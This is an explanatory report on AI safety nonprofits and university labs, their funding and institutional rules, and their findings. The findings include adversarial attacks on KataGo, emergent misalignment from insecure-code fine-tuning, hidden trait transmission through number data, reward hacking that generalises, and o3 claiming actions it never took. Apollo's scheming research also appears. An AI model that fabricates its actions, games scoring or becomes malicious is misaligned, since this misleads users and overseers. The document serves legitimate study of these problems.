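The idea came from Gleave's PhD research, which had shown that one AI agent could learn to make another fail by behaving in ways that looked almost random. Those experiments used simple simulated contests, so there was reason to suspect that a much stronger system would not be vulnerable. Testing this on KataGo meant changing the code of a large program written by other people, then training an opponent against it over a very large number of games.

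The team froze a copy of KataGo so that it could not keep learning, and trained a second program only by playing against that copy. The second program was rewarded for beating this one opponent, whether or not its moves were good Go. It also used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings where KataGo is superhuman. Its main strategy was to get KataGo to form a ring of connected stones and then slowly surround the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones.

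Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the team, learned the trick and beat a leading Go program in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help, the Financial Times reported in February 2023. His wins were important evidence, because a weakness that only another program could exploit might have been a quirk of the test set-up.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* first appeared in November 2022, about four months after FAR AI's launch post, and a leading machine learning conference accepted it for 2023. It has eleven authors, with Gleave and Tony Wang, a PhD student at MIT, as joint first authors. Tom Tseng, Nora Belrose and Joseph Miller worked at FAR AI, as did Pelrine, who was also a doctoral student at McGill University. The Berkeley authors included Russell and another professor, Sergey Levine. About a third of the team were engineers and researchers from a new nonprofit.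 The author list doesn't show who wrote which code, but the project would have been hard to staff with PhD students alone, because each of them needs a dissertation.

CHAI and FAR AI both claimed the result. In *Progress Report*, an account of CHAI's year, Russell (2023) called it "CHAI research" and said that CHAI researchers had beaten the Go program. FAR AI has used the same work as evidence of its own record. Both claims are fair, since Gleave belonged to both institutions. Anyone who compares universities with nonprofits by counting papers will therefore have to count this one twice or assign it arbitrarily to one side.

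The next stage took place largely outside universities. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, Pelrine, Wang, Gleave and one other researcher tested three ways to repair the weakness. Some repairs stopped the known attack, but none withstood an opponent newly trained to find another. Of the five, only Wang had a main post at a university.

### Are large projects possible on campus?

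FAR AI says it works outside universities because some research needs more resources than academia can supply. The podcaster Soroush Pour gave the same reason in October 2023 when he introduced his interview *Scaling AI safety research w/ Adam Gleave*. "Resources" here means money and people, and the evidence from Berkeley is different for each.

University labs probably found it harder to get engineers than money. FAR AI spent just under $3 million on its own research in 2024, which is a lot for one professor but within reach of a well-funded university centre. Students and postdocs need papers of their own, and a lab that wants to employ engineers instead has to hire at the university's pace and on its pay scale.

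CHAI's history suggests that a campus group can get round this without leaving the university. It had engineers on BERI's payroll and stayed productive. In the year to April 2023, its student researchers published 32 papers, and it took on three postdocs and two graduate students. Four students finished their PhDs that year. Gleave went to FAR AI, and the others went to DeepMind, a postdoc at Berkeley and a faculty post at Carnegie Mellon University.

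However, BERI supplied engineers one or two at a time. Its 2023 tax return shows only six employees earning more than $100,000, two of them machine learning engineers. There is no sign that BERI ever gave one professor a team of five or ten under a single manager, which FAR AI could assemble for its own projects. An embedded engineer also needs a professor with time to direct the work, and professors have teaching and many other duties.

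The claim that such research does not fit academia is too broad, but it is reasonable for projects that need a whole team of engineers for a year or more. For smaller projects, help from a charity seems to have been enough. However, CHAI had the unusual advantages of a famous director and a charity whose founder knew the group from the inside. A less well-connected lab might have waited much longer for an engineer.

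The two charities also remained close. Sawyer Bernath, who has run BERI since 2020, was FAR AI's treasurer in 2024. The charities don't compete much, since BERI doesn't run its own research programme and FAR AI no longer mainly provides a service.

### The Berkeley centre in 2026

CHAI is still part of the university, and Russell still directs it. In June 2026 it held its tenth annual workshop, a four-day retreat on the Californian coast. According to CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026), it planned to invite about 250 people, compared with just over 200 at the 2023 event. The programme covered provably beneficial AI, the centre's traditional subject, as well as language model safety and AI governance.

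It also continues to take interns for 12 to 16 weeks, paying $5,000 a month to those who come to Berkeley, according to *CHAI 2026 Internship Opportunities*. Seven mentors were available in the latest round. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships* records a two-year grant of $1.05 million to BERI for the interns' stipends, software and computing power.

The size of the permanent group is harder to determine. In September 2026, CHAI's staff page listed ten faculty members, several of them at other universities, and seven research fellows, mostly postdocs. But the page still described a professor's July 2018 move to Princeton as upcoming, so some of the others may have left too.

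## Truthful AI: a small research group outside the university

Truthful AI formed around one researcher, Owain Evans, and has always done its own research, whereas FAR AI began as a service to universities. Evans earned a PhD at MIT and then worked on alignment at FHI in Oxford and at Ought, a nonprofit whose board he still sits on. In 2021 he and seven co-authors, including FHI's Owen Cotton-Barratt, published *Truthful AI*, a paper on how to develop systems that do not lie. The Berkeley group has the same name.

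Evans moved from Oxford to Berkeley in 2022 to start Truthful AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). FHI had been unable to hire freely for about two years by then, but the dates alone do not show that this was why he left. Evans gives no reason on his website for working outside a university.

### Money, legal form and the link with Berkeley

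The early funding supported a project more than an organisation. Open Philanthropy made three grants totalling $443,716 for Evans's research on situational awareness, a model's knowledge that it is an AI model and of its current circumstances, such as being tested. The grants went to three charities, including BERI, and covered salaries, office space and computing power.

A larger grant in 2023 set up the group itself. It went to Effective Ventures Foundation USA, a charity that was then the legal home of several projects, for a new team under Evans that would test AI models for dangerous capabilities. An early Open Philanthropy notice put the grant at $838,620. Open Philanthropy's *Owain Evans Research Group*, updated in February 2025, lists $1,171,120. The foundation Good Ventures, which pays for many of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists $1,652,076 as of July 2025. The three notices are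 otherwise almost identical, so they probably describe one grant that nearly doubled. Even the highest figure is about a hundredth of what Coefficient Giving promised Resolution in 2026.

Truthful AI's legal form is less clear. Evans calls it a "research non-profit", and MATS's *Truthful AI* describes an independent nonprofit based at Constellation, a Berkeley office shared by many AI safety groups. Both descriptions could fit either a charity with its own 501(c)(3) status or a project under a fiscal sponsor. In 2025 it still got administrative help from another charity, Rethink Priorities, through a programme for new organisations. According to Rethink Priorities' *Announcing Special Projects*, that programme offers outside projects fiscal sponsorship for a fee.

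Evans is also an "affiliate researcher" at CHAI, a link to the University of California, Berkeley, that sometimes confuses outsiders. Hughes's Live Science article *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* described Truthful AI as the university's own AI safety research group. But the grants went to charities, and Evans lists the nonprofit and his CHAI affiliation separately.

### The experiment with insecure code

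Truthful AI's best-known result came out of a project on a different question, how well language models can describe their own habits. The team had fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on examples of risky choices, such as preferring a 50% chance of $100 to a certain $50. The examples did not contain the word "risk", but the model afterwards described its approach to decisions as "bold" and "risk-seeking".

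The researchers then tried the same thing with insecure code. They adapted an existing dataset into 6,000 examples, each pairing a request for code, such as a function that copies a file, with an insecure answer. Nothing in the examples marked the code as unsafe. After this training the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *Misaligned LLMs may spread bad behaviour across tasks* (2026). When the researchers asked it to rate the security of its code out of 100, it answered 15. It rated its own alignment at 40.

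The second rating made the team suspicious. Jan Betley, who led the work, mentioned it to his wife, Anna Sztyber-Betley, a computer scientist at the Warsaw University of Technology, and she suggested asking the model for a napalm recipe. The model refused, as an ordinary chatbot would. The team then asked harmless questions about boredom, or about humans and AI. Some of the answers recommended expired medication as a cure for boredom or said that AIs should enslave humans. The researchers named the effect "emergent misalignment".

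On a small set of questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. On a larger set, the share was 5.9%. The lower figure is probably the better guide to the model's general behaviour, because the researchers had picked the questions in the small set. The model could also give a pleasant answer to a question on one try and a malicious one on the next.

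The copy fine-tuned on sound code had shown that extra training alone did not cause this result, but the flawed code might just have worn away the model's safety training. The team checked this with a "jailbroken" model, fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests. It gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often than the model trained on flawed code, so the two models seem to have been damaged in different ways. The team also got misaligned answers without any code, by fine-tuning on lists of numbers with ugly associations, such as 666 and the neo-Nazi code 1488.

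The most interesting control used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user had a legitimate educational reason for wanting it. Most of the effect disappeared. Since the code was the same, this suggested that the model had learned something about the apparent intention behind it. Later evidence on this control is mixed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that Dickson (2025), a study of open models, found the educational version still significantly more misaligned than the original model. In the 2026 paper's own experiments, the ratings did not separate the two.

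### Replications, limits and explanations

A group at Imperial College London published results showing a stronger version of the effect in June 2025, four months after Truthful AI's paper. It fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice about extreme sports. These models gave malicious answers about 40% of the time, Quanta Magazine reported, and their answers were more coherent than those of the code-trained models. That made them more useful for studying the cause.

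The most sceptical university study, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), came from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. It reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models, training each several times from different random starting points. Only two showed the effect consistently. Larger models were more susceptible, which fits Truthful AI's finding that GPT-4o mini showed no misalignment unless asked for code. Dickson's study of open models also found low rates, well under 1%, though still about ten times the rate in the original models.

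Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of the models at intervals during fine-tuning and tested each one. The misalignment appeared late, when the models had almost finished learning the task, and stopping earlier usually prevented it. They conclude that the misalignment comes from too much training and can be avoided. This helps developers who already know what to look for. But in the study's medical experiments early stopping worked in only 67% of cases, and the link with size suggests that the problem would be worst in the large models that outsiders find hardest to study.

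In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) had less success avoiding it. They varied the speed of learning during training, hoping to find a model that had mastered the narrow task and remained well behaved elsewhere, but found no strong example among models that had learned the task equally well. The two papers may be compatible if the misalignment comes with the last small gains on the task, because a model stopped early would not have made those gains.

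Several groups have tried to explain why the behaviour spreads. In June 2025, OpenAI researchers suggested that a model learns many "personas" from its original training data, and that bad examples strengthen an immoral one. They could also reverse the effect with further fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) offers a way to predict the spread before any fine-tuning. Its researchers measured how close each test question was to the planned training examples in the original model's internal representations. In all twelve settings they tried, closer questions got more malicious answers after fine-tuning. For three of their four datasets, though, the closest questions also tended to be the most open-ended, such as a request for a poem, and these leave more room for a malicious answer. The researchers could rule out open-endedness as the full explanation only for insecure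 code.

There is also some evidence that the models go wrong in similar ways internally. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked the attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one word to another, by their contribution to the misaligned behaviour. Three of the five highest-ranked heads were in the same places in every fine-tuned model.

Evans told Quanta in 2025 that his team did not have a full explanation. These studies have narrowed the question considerably, and the main finding still holds in a more limited form. Narrow training can make some models, especially large ones, broadly malicious. How often this happens varies greatly with the data and the length of training.

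### Who wrote the paper

Eight people signed the original paper. Their affiliations, mostly as Evans's website gave them in September 2025, were as follows.

| Author | Affiliation | Type of institution |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Betley | Truthful AI | Nonprofit |
| Daniel Tan | University College London (PhD student) | University |
| Niels Warncke | Center on Long-Term Risk | Nonprofit |
| Anna Sztyber-Betley | Warsaw University of Technology | University |
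| Xuchan Bao | University of Toronto (PhD student) | University |
| Martín Soto | UK AI Security Institute | Government |
| Nathan Labenz | The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast | Independent |
| Owain Evans | Truthful AI, with an affiliation at CHAI | Nonprofit |

Three of the eight authors were at universities, or four if Evans's affiliation counts. Only two worked mainly for Truthful AI, but Evans lists four of the eight, Betley, Tan, Bao and Soto, among the people he has mentored. The nonprofit directed the project, and people with jobs or degree courses elsewhere did much of the work.

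### What the training run cost

Fine-tuning GPT-4o through OpenAI's paid service cost $25 per million tokens of training data, according to OpenAI's *Introducing vision to the fine-tuning API* (2024). A token is a word or part of a word. If an average example, request and answer together, was 500 tokens long, and the model went through the data once, the cost of the main run was:

6,000 examples × 500 tokens = 3 million tokens

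3 million tokens × $25 per million = $75

The example length is an assumption, and it is generous for a short function. If the examples were three times as long and the model went through them three times, the bill would still be only $675. At OpenAI's price of $15 per million output tokens, testing with 10,000 answers of 300 tokens each would have cost $45. The whole project needed many more runs for controls and repeats, but a hundred runs at $75 each would cost $7,500.

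Almost any university lab could have paid that. One of Truthful AI's job adverts, *Research Scientist*, offers a salary of $150,000 to $275,000 or more. At the bottom of that range, $75 is about one hour's pay. The experiment was also cheap enough to be a side project. After a discussion in a reading group at FAR AI's shared office, researchers repeated it with 18 different settings and three random starting points for each, which makes 54 training runs. They described the work in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*

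### Why it happened there

If money for computing did not decide where the experiment took place, the people and their previous work probably mattered more. Five of the eight people who wrote the insecure code paper had also written the one on risky choices, which came out a month earlier, in January 2025. They already had a method for fine-tuning a model and questioning it about itself, and they noticed the strange self-rating because they routinely asked for one. A professor who had read about the method could have ordered the same fine-tuning run, but would have had no particular reason to.

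Truthful AI could also employ Betley full-time. He had been a software developer for over a decade before switching to AI safety in 2023 through two short training programmes. A computer science department might have hired him as a research engineer, but he would have been less likely to lead a project there.

Freedom from teaching must also have helped, though it's hard to say how much, because two authors were PhD students and a third worked at a technical university. The terms of the grant probably mattered less. Open Philanthropy's money was for evaluating dangerous capabilities, and a study of malicious answers is close enough to that. Federal grants also generally let a professor follow up a surprising result within the same project. Federal funding is slow when a researcher has to wait for a new grant, and a $75 experiment doesn't need one.

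Universities moved quickly once the finding was public. Imperial's group collected new datasets, trained its models and published within four months. Truthful AI's advantage seems to have been a small team that worked on one line of questions for years. A university lab can do the same if it can keep its people.

### Later work and publication in Nature

Truthful AI published several related papers in 2025. In June its researchers extended the finding to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *School of Reward Hacks*, published in August, describes how models fine-tuned to cheat on harmless tasks by exploiting flaws in the scoring also became misaligned in other ways. This matters because models sometimes learn to cheat in ordinary training, without anyone choosing bad examples.

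In July 2025, a team including Evans, Betley and James Chua of Truthful AI first reported "subliminal learning". The team instructed a "teacher" model, GPT-4.1, to have a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it generate only sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" copy of GPT-4.1 on those numbers. Asked for its favourite animal or tree, the student named the teacher's favourite over 60% of the time, while a student whose teacher had no favourite gave the same answer 12% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026).

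The same thing happened with a misaligned teacher, whose student gave harmful answers even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Those associations therefore can't explain the result. Traits passed on mainly when teacher and student were the same model. Companies often train new models on the output of older ones, so a filter that removes only offensive content could let an unwanted trait through. But a favourite animal is a very simple trait, and the researchers acknowledge that they do not know how more complex ones would behave, or how the numbers carry the signal.

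Anthropic had a larger part in this project than any university did. Evans had mentored the two first authors, Alex Cloud and Minh Le, who were working at Anthropic by September 2025, as was their co-author Sam Marks. Sztyber-Betley was the only one of the eight authors whose main post was at a university.

Both findings have since appeared in *Nature*, a peer-reviewed journal. Its publisher's notices give the details:

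- "Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment", by Betley and colleagues, volume 649, pages 584–589, announced on 15 January 2026;
- "Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data", by Cloud and colleagues, volume 652, pages 615–621, announced on 16 April 2026.

The first is the insecure-code paper under a new title. A leading machine learning conference had already accepted it for a talk in 2025, and the journal article came almost a year after the first version, when other groups had begun to build on it. In the Science Media Centre's *"Bad behaviour" begets "bad behaviour" in AI*, Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute called the method sound and noted that the new version added robustness checks on the earlier findings. Schreiber and Goldstein published their findings on the limits of the effect four months after the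 journal article.

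## Transluce: a nonprofit led by a serving professor

Jacob Steinhardt is much more closely tied to the University of California, Berkeley, than Owain Evans is. He is a professor of statistics and computer science there and runs a research group, one of the two labs that FAR AI worked with at the start. He is also chief executive of Transluce, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for examining other AI systems. He launched it in October 2024 with Sarah Schwettmann, its chief scientist, who had already founded two other nonprofits. MATS's *Jacob Steinhardt* lists both jobs as current.

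Adam Gleave also started a nonprofit while at Berkeley, but he was a PhD student and left the university when he graduated. A professor has classes to teach and students who depend on them for years, so the university has a much stronger claim on their time.

### How a professor can hold both jobs

Oxford had refused to let Allan Dafoe combine his post with a job at DeepMind. The University of California has no general ban of this kind, but its *Conflict of Commitment and Outside Activities of Faculty Members* (2020) requires prior written approval for outside employment, executive posts, founding a company, and research or grant administration for another body. UC Santa Barbara's *Conflict of Commitment and Outside Professional Activities* specifies that this includes executive posts in nonprofits. Approval usually lasts one year and never more than five. Consulting and board membership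 need only an annual report.

The university also limits how much time a professor can spend on outside professional work, paid or unpaid. On a nine-month contract, the limit is 39 days over the academic year, or about one day a week. There is no limit in summer unless the professor draws extra university pay, in which case it is again one day a week. Thirteen free summer weeks would add 65 working days, bringing the total to 104, or 40% of a full-time year, which is not much for the chief executive of a growing organisation.

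A professor who needs more than the 39 days can ask for permission to exceed them, move to a part-time appointment, or take unpaid leave, when the limit does not apply. Under the University of California's *Leaves of Absence/Other Leaves Without Pay* (2025), service to a nonprofit is an acceptable reason for leave. The leave should improve the professor's later contribution to the university, which also considers the department's teaching needs when deciding. Leave lasts up to a year and can be renewed, though not indefinitely, and normally only tenured faculty may take more than one year.

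Steinhardt's rank therefore matters. MATS describes him as an assistant professor, but SCAI's *Jacob Steinhardt*, a biography for an AI conference in Singapore, calls him an associate professor, a rank that normally carries tenure at Berkeley. Neither MATS nor LawZero's *Jacob Steinhardt* mentions leave or a part-time appointment.

Professors on leave must still follow the other rules. They need the department's written approval before involving a student they teach or supervise in outside work, even if neither is paid, and the student's involvement must not affect the student's grades. They also may not make significant use of university facilities for outside work. Steinhardt therefore needs approval before his own PhD students can work for Transluce, and he cannot make significant use of Berkeley's machines for its experiments.

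Ownership of the results depends partly on the same separation. The university's patent policy requires employees to assign their inventions to the university, except those that come from permitted consulting done without university facilities. The boundary can be hard to draw when a professor studies the same subject in both jobs. UC Davis' *UC OATS APM 025/671 Outside Professional Activities Guidance* recommends that academics keep a record of their discussions with the department chair about outside work, to help prevent disputes over inventions. Transluce has less at stake in such disputes than a company would, because it releases much of its software as open source.

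The 39-day limit applies to a professor's time. Separate conflict-of-interest policies deal with money, and one of them covers the disclosure of financial interests in private sponsors of research. That policy would probably matter if Transluce paid for a project in Steinhardt's own lab. But nobody owns shares in a charity, so a professor who runs one can gain only a salary from its success.

The University of California revised its rules on outside activities after a 2021 audit of foreign influence on its research. According to its *Issuance of Revisions to Academic Personnel Manual Section 025* (2023), the university narrowed the first draft after faculty objected that it would harm research and academic freedom. The final version, in force from July 2024, requires approval for many appointments at outside research institutes. It also treats office space, equipment and staff from an outside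 source as compensation, unless they are gifts with nothing expected in return. If Transluce lent an engineer to Steinhardt's campus lab in exchange for work on a joint project, he would have to report it. An engineer from BERI would more likely count as a gift, because BERI asks for nothing in return.

### The founders' argument for independence

In their launch letter, Steinhardt and Schwettmann wrote that AI companies "cannot be the primary arbiters of their safety" because their commercial interests conflict with that role. Transluce would build tools for inspecting AI models, release them openly so that outside experts could find flaws in the tools, and try them first on models that anyone can download. It would then work with companies and governments to bring their private tests up to the same standard.

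The letter contains no criticism of universities, and the founders wanted academics to give feedback on their tools. Their argument explains why Transluce is not part of an AI company, but not why it is separate from Berkeley, since a university lab is also independent of AI companies, at least if they do not fund it.

One reader of the letter objected to the openness, arguing that if everyone can use a test, companies can adjust their models until they pass it, and the result stops meaning much. The reader suggested offering evaluation as a service, so the tester would at least know how many attempts a company had made. This is a real weakness of public tests, but secret tests require outsiders to trust whoever runs them.

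### An $11 million budget

The better clues to why Transluce is a separate organisation are in its budget. In a fundraising appeal from around the end of 2025, Transluce sought $11 million for the year, $2 million of it through Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects. It gave the split in percentages, which come to these sums:

| Purpose | Share | $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Existing research | 60% | 6.60 |
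| Testing new models and urgent risks | 15% | 1.65 |
| Governance and public accountability | 10% | 1.10 |
| New research areas | 10% | 1.10 |
| Office, operations and legal costs | 5% | 0.55 |

The first line would pay for more research engineers, ten times as much computing power and a dedicated infrastructure team, which keeps software and machines running for everyone else. Few university labs have such a team. The new research areas include emergent misalignment, the effect that Truthful AI found, and harmful behaviour among groups of AI agents.

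The 5% Transluce plans to spend on overhead is low even for a nonprofit. FAR AI recorded about 13% of its 2024 spending as administration, though the two figures may not cover the same costs. Transluce's actual spending may also differ from its plan.

About 20% of Transluce's funding was already earned revenue, which it hoped to develop into "a sustainable business". Donations would pay for public-interest work that customers would not buy. The appeal does not name the paying customers, but Anthropic and Google DeepMind use Transluce's main tool. Transluce is also a contractor to the EU AI Office, which enforces European rules on the most capable models. If AI companies provide much of the revenue, Transluce will depend partly on businesses whose products it judges.

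Other nonprofits have set firmer limits, such as FAR AI's 10% cap on income from for-profit developers. Guidelight and Encode take no money from the leading AI companies, according to MINT Research's *Guidelight and Encode, which refuse lab money, organized the pacing letter* (2026). Two former OpenAI safety leads founded Guidelight, which grades companies against its own safety standards and also refuses donations from their staff. Refusing lab money is easier for an organisation that writes standards than for one that wants to multiply its computing budget by ten.

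### Docent and the testing of o3

Transluce's main tool is Docent, which helps people study AI agents. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) announced its preview release in March 2025. In an AI agent, a language model works through a task in many steps and uses other software along the way. The transcript of everything an agent did on one task can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. A researcher who tests an agent on a few hundred tasks cannot read every transcript and may look only at the final score.

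Docent uses language models to search the transcripts for patterns. It can show that a score is misleading because the agent failed an impossible task or passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Transluce's *Welcome to Docent* also describes comparing versions of a model saved at different stages of training to find out what changed.

By the time of the appeal, more than 25 organisations had used Docent, including AI companies, government evaluators, the hedge fund Bridgewater and academic labs at Princeton and the University of Illinois. Anthropic used it in its safety analysis of Claude 4 before release. This list is Transluce's own and does not show how much any of the organisations rely on the tool. But Neel Nanda, a well-known interpretability researcher, called Docent influential in a comment on the appeal.

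Transluce became better known to the public through its tests of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI gave it access to before releasing the model in April 2025. Transluce found that o3 often claimed to have taken actions for the user that it had not taken. In one case, TechSpot reported, o3 said it had run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT" and copied the results into its answer, which it could not do.

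Neil Chowdhury, a Transluce researcher who had worked at OpenAI, suggested that the reinforcement learning used for o3 might amplify faults that earlier training methods had reduced. Testing this hypothesis properly would have required training similar models with and without the suspected step. Transluce could not do this because it had access to o3 but not to OpenAI's training process.

Some of Transluce's other work is closer to ordinary academic research. It trains models called "investigator agents" to find prompts that make another model misbehave. Many harmful behaviours are so rare that a few thousand ordinary prompts will not reveal them. Transluce developed a reinforcement learning method for finding these cases and used it to show that some open models would recommend self-harm to users. It also publishes automatically generated descriptions of what individual neurons in a model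 respond to. With other evaluators, it released AEF-1, a standard for the minimum access and independence that outside testers should have.

### What a university lab could do under contract

A university lab could have done the research on investigator agents and neurons. The work produces papers and suits PhD students, and Steinhardt has a campus group that could take it on. A university could also advise the EU AI Office, since universities regularly sign contracts with governments, and professors often help write technical standards.

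Docent would be harder for a university lab to maintain. A lab could build the first version, which had four authors, and release it for free. But 25 organisations that rely on a tool expect someone to fix it quickly when it breaks, year after year, and the student who wrote the code will graduate. A university can hire permanent software staff for this, as some large research centres do, but it needs steady funding to pay them. If the professor did the work, it would soon compete with teaching. The University of California allows consulting or outside services that interfere with a professor's regular duties only during unpaid leave.

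The test of o3 fits a university worst, because the company may want some findings kept private and universities resist vetoes over publication. The tester also has to meet the company's release date, and a student could not count on using the work in a dissertation. For a professor working as a consultant, 39 days is a tight allowance alongside other outside commitments. After the release, any competent lab could have found the invented actions using the public version of o3, but its report would probably have come out weeks later, when far fewer people were paying attention.

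Transluce gives Steinhardt things that his campus group would struggle to provide, mainly a permanent engineering staff and the ability to sign awkward contracts quickly. It competes with AI companies for engineers and has to pay accordingly.

### LawZero in Montréal

Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal and one of the founders of modern deep learning, set up LawZero, a nonprofit on a similar pattern, in June 2025. It is trying to build AI that answers questions and estimates probabilities without pursuing goals or acting on its own. Such a system could help scientists or check the actions of ordinary AI agents. According to LawZero, donors to its first phase included Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy, Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of powerful technology.

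Bengio's reasons resemble those of Transluce's founders. The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems* reports that he wanted to do the research away from commercial pressure. Like them, he objected to companies, not universities. LawZero began inside Mila, an AI institute that grew out of a collaboration between the Université de Montréal and McGill University, and Mila lists the launch among its achievements of the year. Mila is itself a nonprofit, so Bengio was used to working in an organisation that is close to a university but not a department of one.

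Yoshua Bengio planned to give up his post as Mila's scientific director to concentrate on LawZero. His website now describes him as Mila's founder and scientific advisor, a full professor, and LawZero's co-president and scientific director. LawZero's other co-president is its executive director. So Bengio kept his professorship but gave up a management job, and he shares the running of the nonprofit. That is probably easier to sustain than Steinhardt's position, because Steinhardt is Transluce's only chief executive.

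Transluce and LawZero are also connected. Bengio advises Transluce, and LawZero lists Transluce's chief executive among its people, along with professors at Toronto, Stanford and two institutions in Montréal. LawZero can draw on academics without persuading them to resign, because they can hold a role there alongside a university post.

Bengio told Axios (*AI pioneer Bengio launches $30M nonprofit to rethink safety*, 2025) that LawZero's first $30 million should fund its basic research for about 18 months, until around the end of 2026. Axios thought larger sums might be hard to raise. Bengio was not worried and mentioned governments as possible funders. In January 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that his latest research pointed to a technical solution to the worst risks, and that his optimism had risen "by a big margin". But LawZero wants to build a new kind of AI system as well as study existing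 ones, so it is likely to need far more computing power than Transluce if the research goes well.

### Apollo Research becomes a company

Both Transluce and LawZero may eventually need more money than donors will give. Apollo Research had the same problem. It studies scheming, in which an AI model hides its real aims from the people who oversee it, and it tests new models for AI companies. It started in 2023 as a project under a fiscal sponsor. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC), a company whose charter names a public benefit that the directors must weigh against the shareholders' interests (Apollo Research, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic are also PBCs.

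Apollo's stated reasons were that AI companies wanted more of its research and testing, and that a nonprofit would struggle to serve them as demand grew. It also expected safety tools to become a large market. Investors had provided the first money for a separate team that would build products, starting with software that monitors AI coding agents. Philanthropy would continue to pay for some of the research and the governance work.

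A charity may not simply give its assets to private owners, so Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property, and the new company bought it from the nonprofit at that price. The nonprofit's remaining funds will go to work that fits its original mission. Apollo had told its funders since 2023 that it might convert, so the announcement should not have surprised them.

To protect its mission, Apollo reserved the third seat on its board, and the sixth if the board grows that large, for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI. These directors have one vote in three now and would have two in six on the larger board, so they can argue and publicise a disagreement but cannot win a vote by themselves.

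So far there is little sign that Apollo has neglected research. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes a new programme on why scheming arises in training, a product called Watcher that can block an agent's unwanted actions, and plans for a Washington office. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, testified to the US Senate on misaligned AI in September. However, less than a year has passed, and the investors have not yet had much reason to press for profits.

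Apollo Research has also moved closer to the companies it tests. In September 2026 it argued that outside evaluators need the same access as employees, because tests of a finished model miss problems that arise earlier in training. Two months later it described a pilot with OpenAI in which six evaluators worked for four months across training, testing and internal use, with public reports. Transluce lacked this kind of access and could only guess at the cause of o3's fabrications. A professor with 39 days a year could hardly take part in such a pilot. This access also makes evaluators more dependent on the company's goodwill, which public reporting only partly offsets.

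### The argument over for-profit safety groups

Carol and a co-author from Manifund make the general case for such moves in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. A company can sell shares to investors, which a charity cannot, and can offer shares to staff. It also learns quickly whether its product is useful because customers stop paying if it isn't, while a nonprofit may wait three to twelve months between rounds of fundraising. The post's examples of nonprofits that created companies in order to grow are Apollo and Elicit. Elicit, an AI research assistant, came out of Ought, where Evans once worked.

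The post concedes that the law does little to make a PBC put its public benefit first, though the form gives directors some protection against pressure from investors. It also accepts that a company earns money only from things it can withhold from people who do not pay. Much of alignment science cannot meet that condition. For example, Truthful AI's finding about insecure code was useful to every AI developer as soon as it was public, and nobody would have paid for it in advance.

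A grantmaker replied in the comments that the post understated the drawbacks of companies. Donors may soon have far more money to give, which could make this an unusually good time to start an ambitious nonprofit. The size and speed of Resolution's grant support this view. Carol doubted that more money would speed up grantmaking in general, because grantmakers seem to hold back mainly for fear of funding harmful or poor projects. Resolution's founders were already well known, so their experience does not show how newcomers would fare.

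Luthien, a much smaller group, is an example of the newcomer's problem. It also moved from nonprofit to PBC in 2026, partly because it had joined a start-up programme that accepted only for-profit companies. Grants came too slowly, and the tax authorities had not yet decided whether donations to it were tax-deductible. Its safeguards are weaker than Apollo's. Its charter provides for a director to guard the mission, but the founders have put off the appointment without setting a date.

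Transluce has a product that customers might pay for, so it could face the same choice. Its research on neurons and its public tests of new models would probably still need donors, which a company would find harder to attract. Conversion would also complicate Steinhardt's position at Berkeley. The University of California counts shares as compensation for outside work, and he would have a personal stake in a company whose research overlaps with his students'. He could still ask for approval, but the university would have much more reason to worry about which of his two employers owned an idea.

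## Northeastern University's shared model service and how each side gets computing power

Transluce plans to buy ten times as much computing power as it had. David Bau, an assistant professor of computer science at Northeastern University in Boston, directs the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which runs large open models on a publicly funded supercomputer. Researchers elsewhere can examine and alter the models over the internet while they run, free of charge, so they don't have to buy the chips themselves.

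### Working inside a model from a distance

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Interpretability researchers read or change these numbers to find out which ones cause a behaviour. The AI companies' paid services return only the model's answer, so outsiders need an open model for this work. If the model is large, they normally have to split it across many chips and adapt their code to work with the pieces, which takes engineering skill.

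*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a way round this. The user installs a free programming library called NNsight, registers for a key, and writes the experiment on a laptop in a few lines of ordinary code. NNsight converts the code into a small file that lists each operation and its place in the model, and sends the file to NDIF instead of running the code on the laptop. NDIF's server runs the model on the user's text, carries out each operation when the calculation reaches the right point, and returns only the numbers the user asked to keep.

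In one example, the user gives an 8-billion-parameter model the words "The truth is the" and sets three neurons in a middle layer to a high value. The model then produces a word with the opposite meaning, such as "lie" instead of "truth". The user can test code like this on a small model at home, then switch to a large remote one by changing the model's name and one setting.

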